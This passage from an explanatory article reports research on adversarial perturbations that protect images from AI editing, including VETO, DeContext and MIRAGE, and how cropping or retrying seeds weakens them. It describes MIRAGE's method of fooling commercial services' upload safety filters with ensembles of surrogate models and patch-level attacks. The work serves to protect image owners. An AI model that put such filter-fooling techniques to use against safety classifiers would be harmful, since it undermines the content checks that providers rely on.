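The protection transferred to all four related models, including the smaller one, which isn't a direct descendant of the surrogate. But at the same budget, cropping a protected picture restored edit success on the original editor to 96% of its unprotected rate.

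A stranger can also retry an edit until it works. Over five attempts with different random seeds, the share of pictures with at least one successful edit rose from 3.3% to 7.3% for VETO, and from 31.3% to 51.7% for DeContext at a budget of 32.

Images are harder to protect against commercial editors, because the image's owner has no access to the editor's weights. Estimating gradients by querying the editor would take thousands of requests and cost more than $50 per image, according to *MIRAGE*. In its tests on OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, earlier protections seldom worked.

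MIRAGE instead protects a picture by making the filter that screens uploads reject it. It computes the perturbation on several open surrogate models that compare images with text or detect prohibited content. The attack succeeded more than 88% of the time on all three services. In ablations, its success depended on using several surrogates and on attacking both the whole picture and smaller patches. These choices resemble the ensembles and varied inputs that improve transfer between classifiers.

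MIRAGE targets a filter that is in effect a classifier, and the generator never processes the picture, so its success doesn't show that a perturbation can disrupt a commercial generator. Grebe and colleagues also point out that people can avoid the filter altogether by running an open editor on their own computer.
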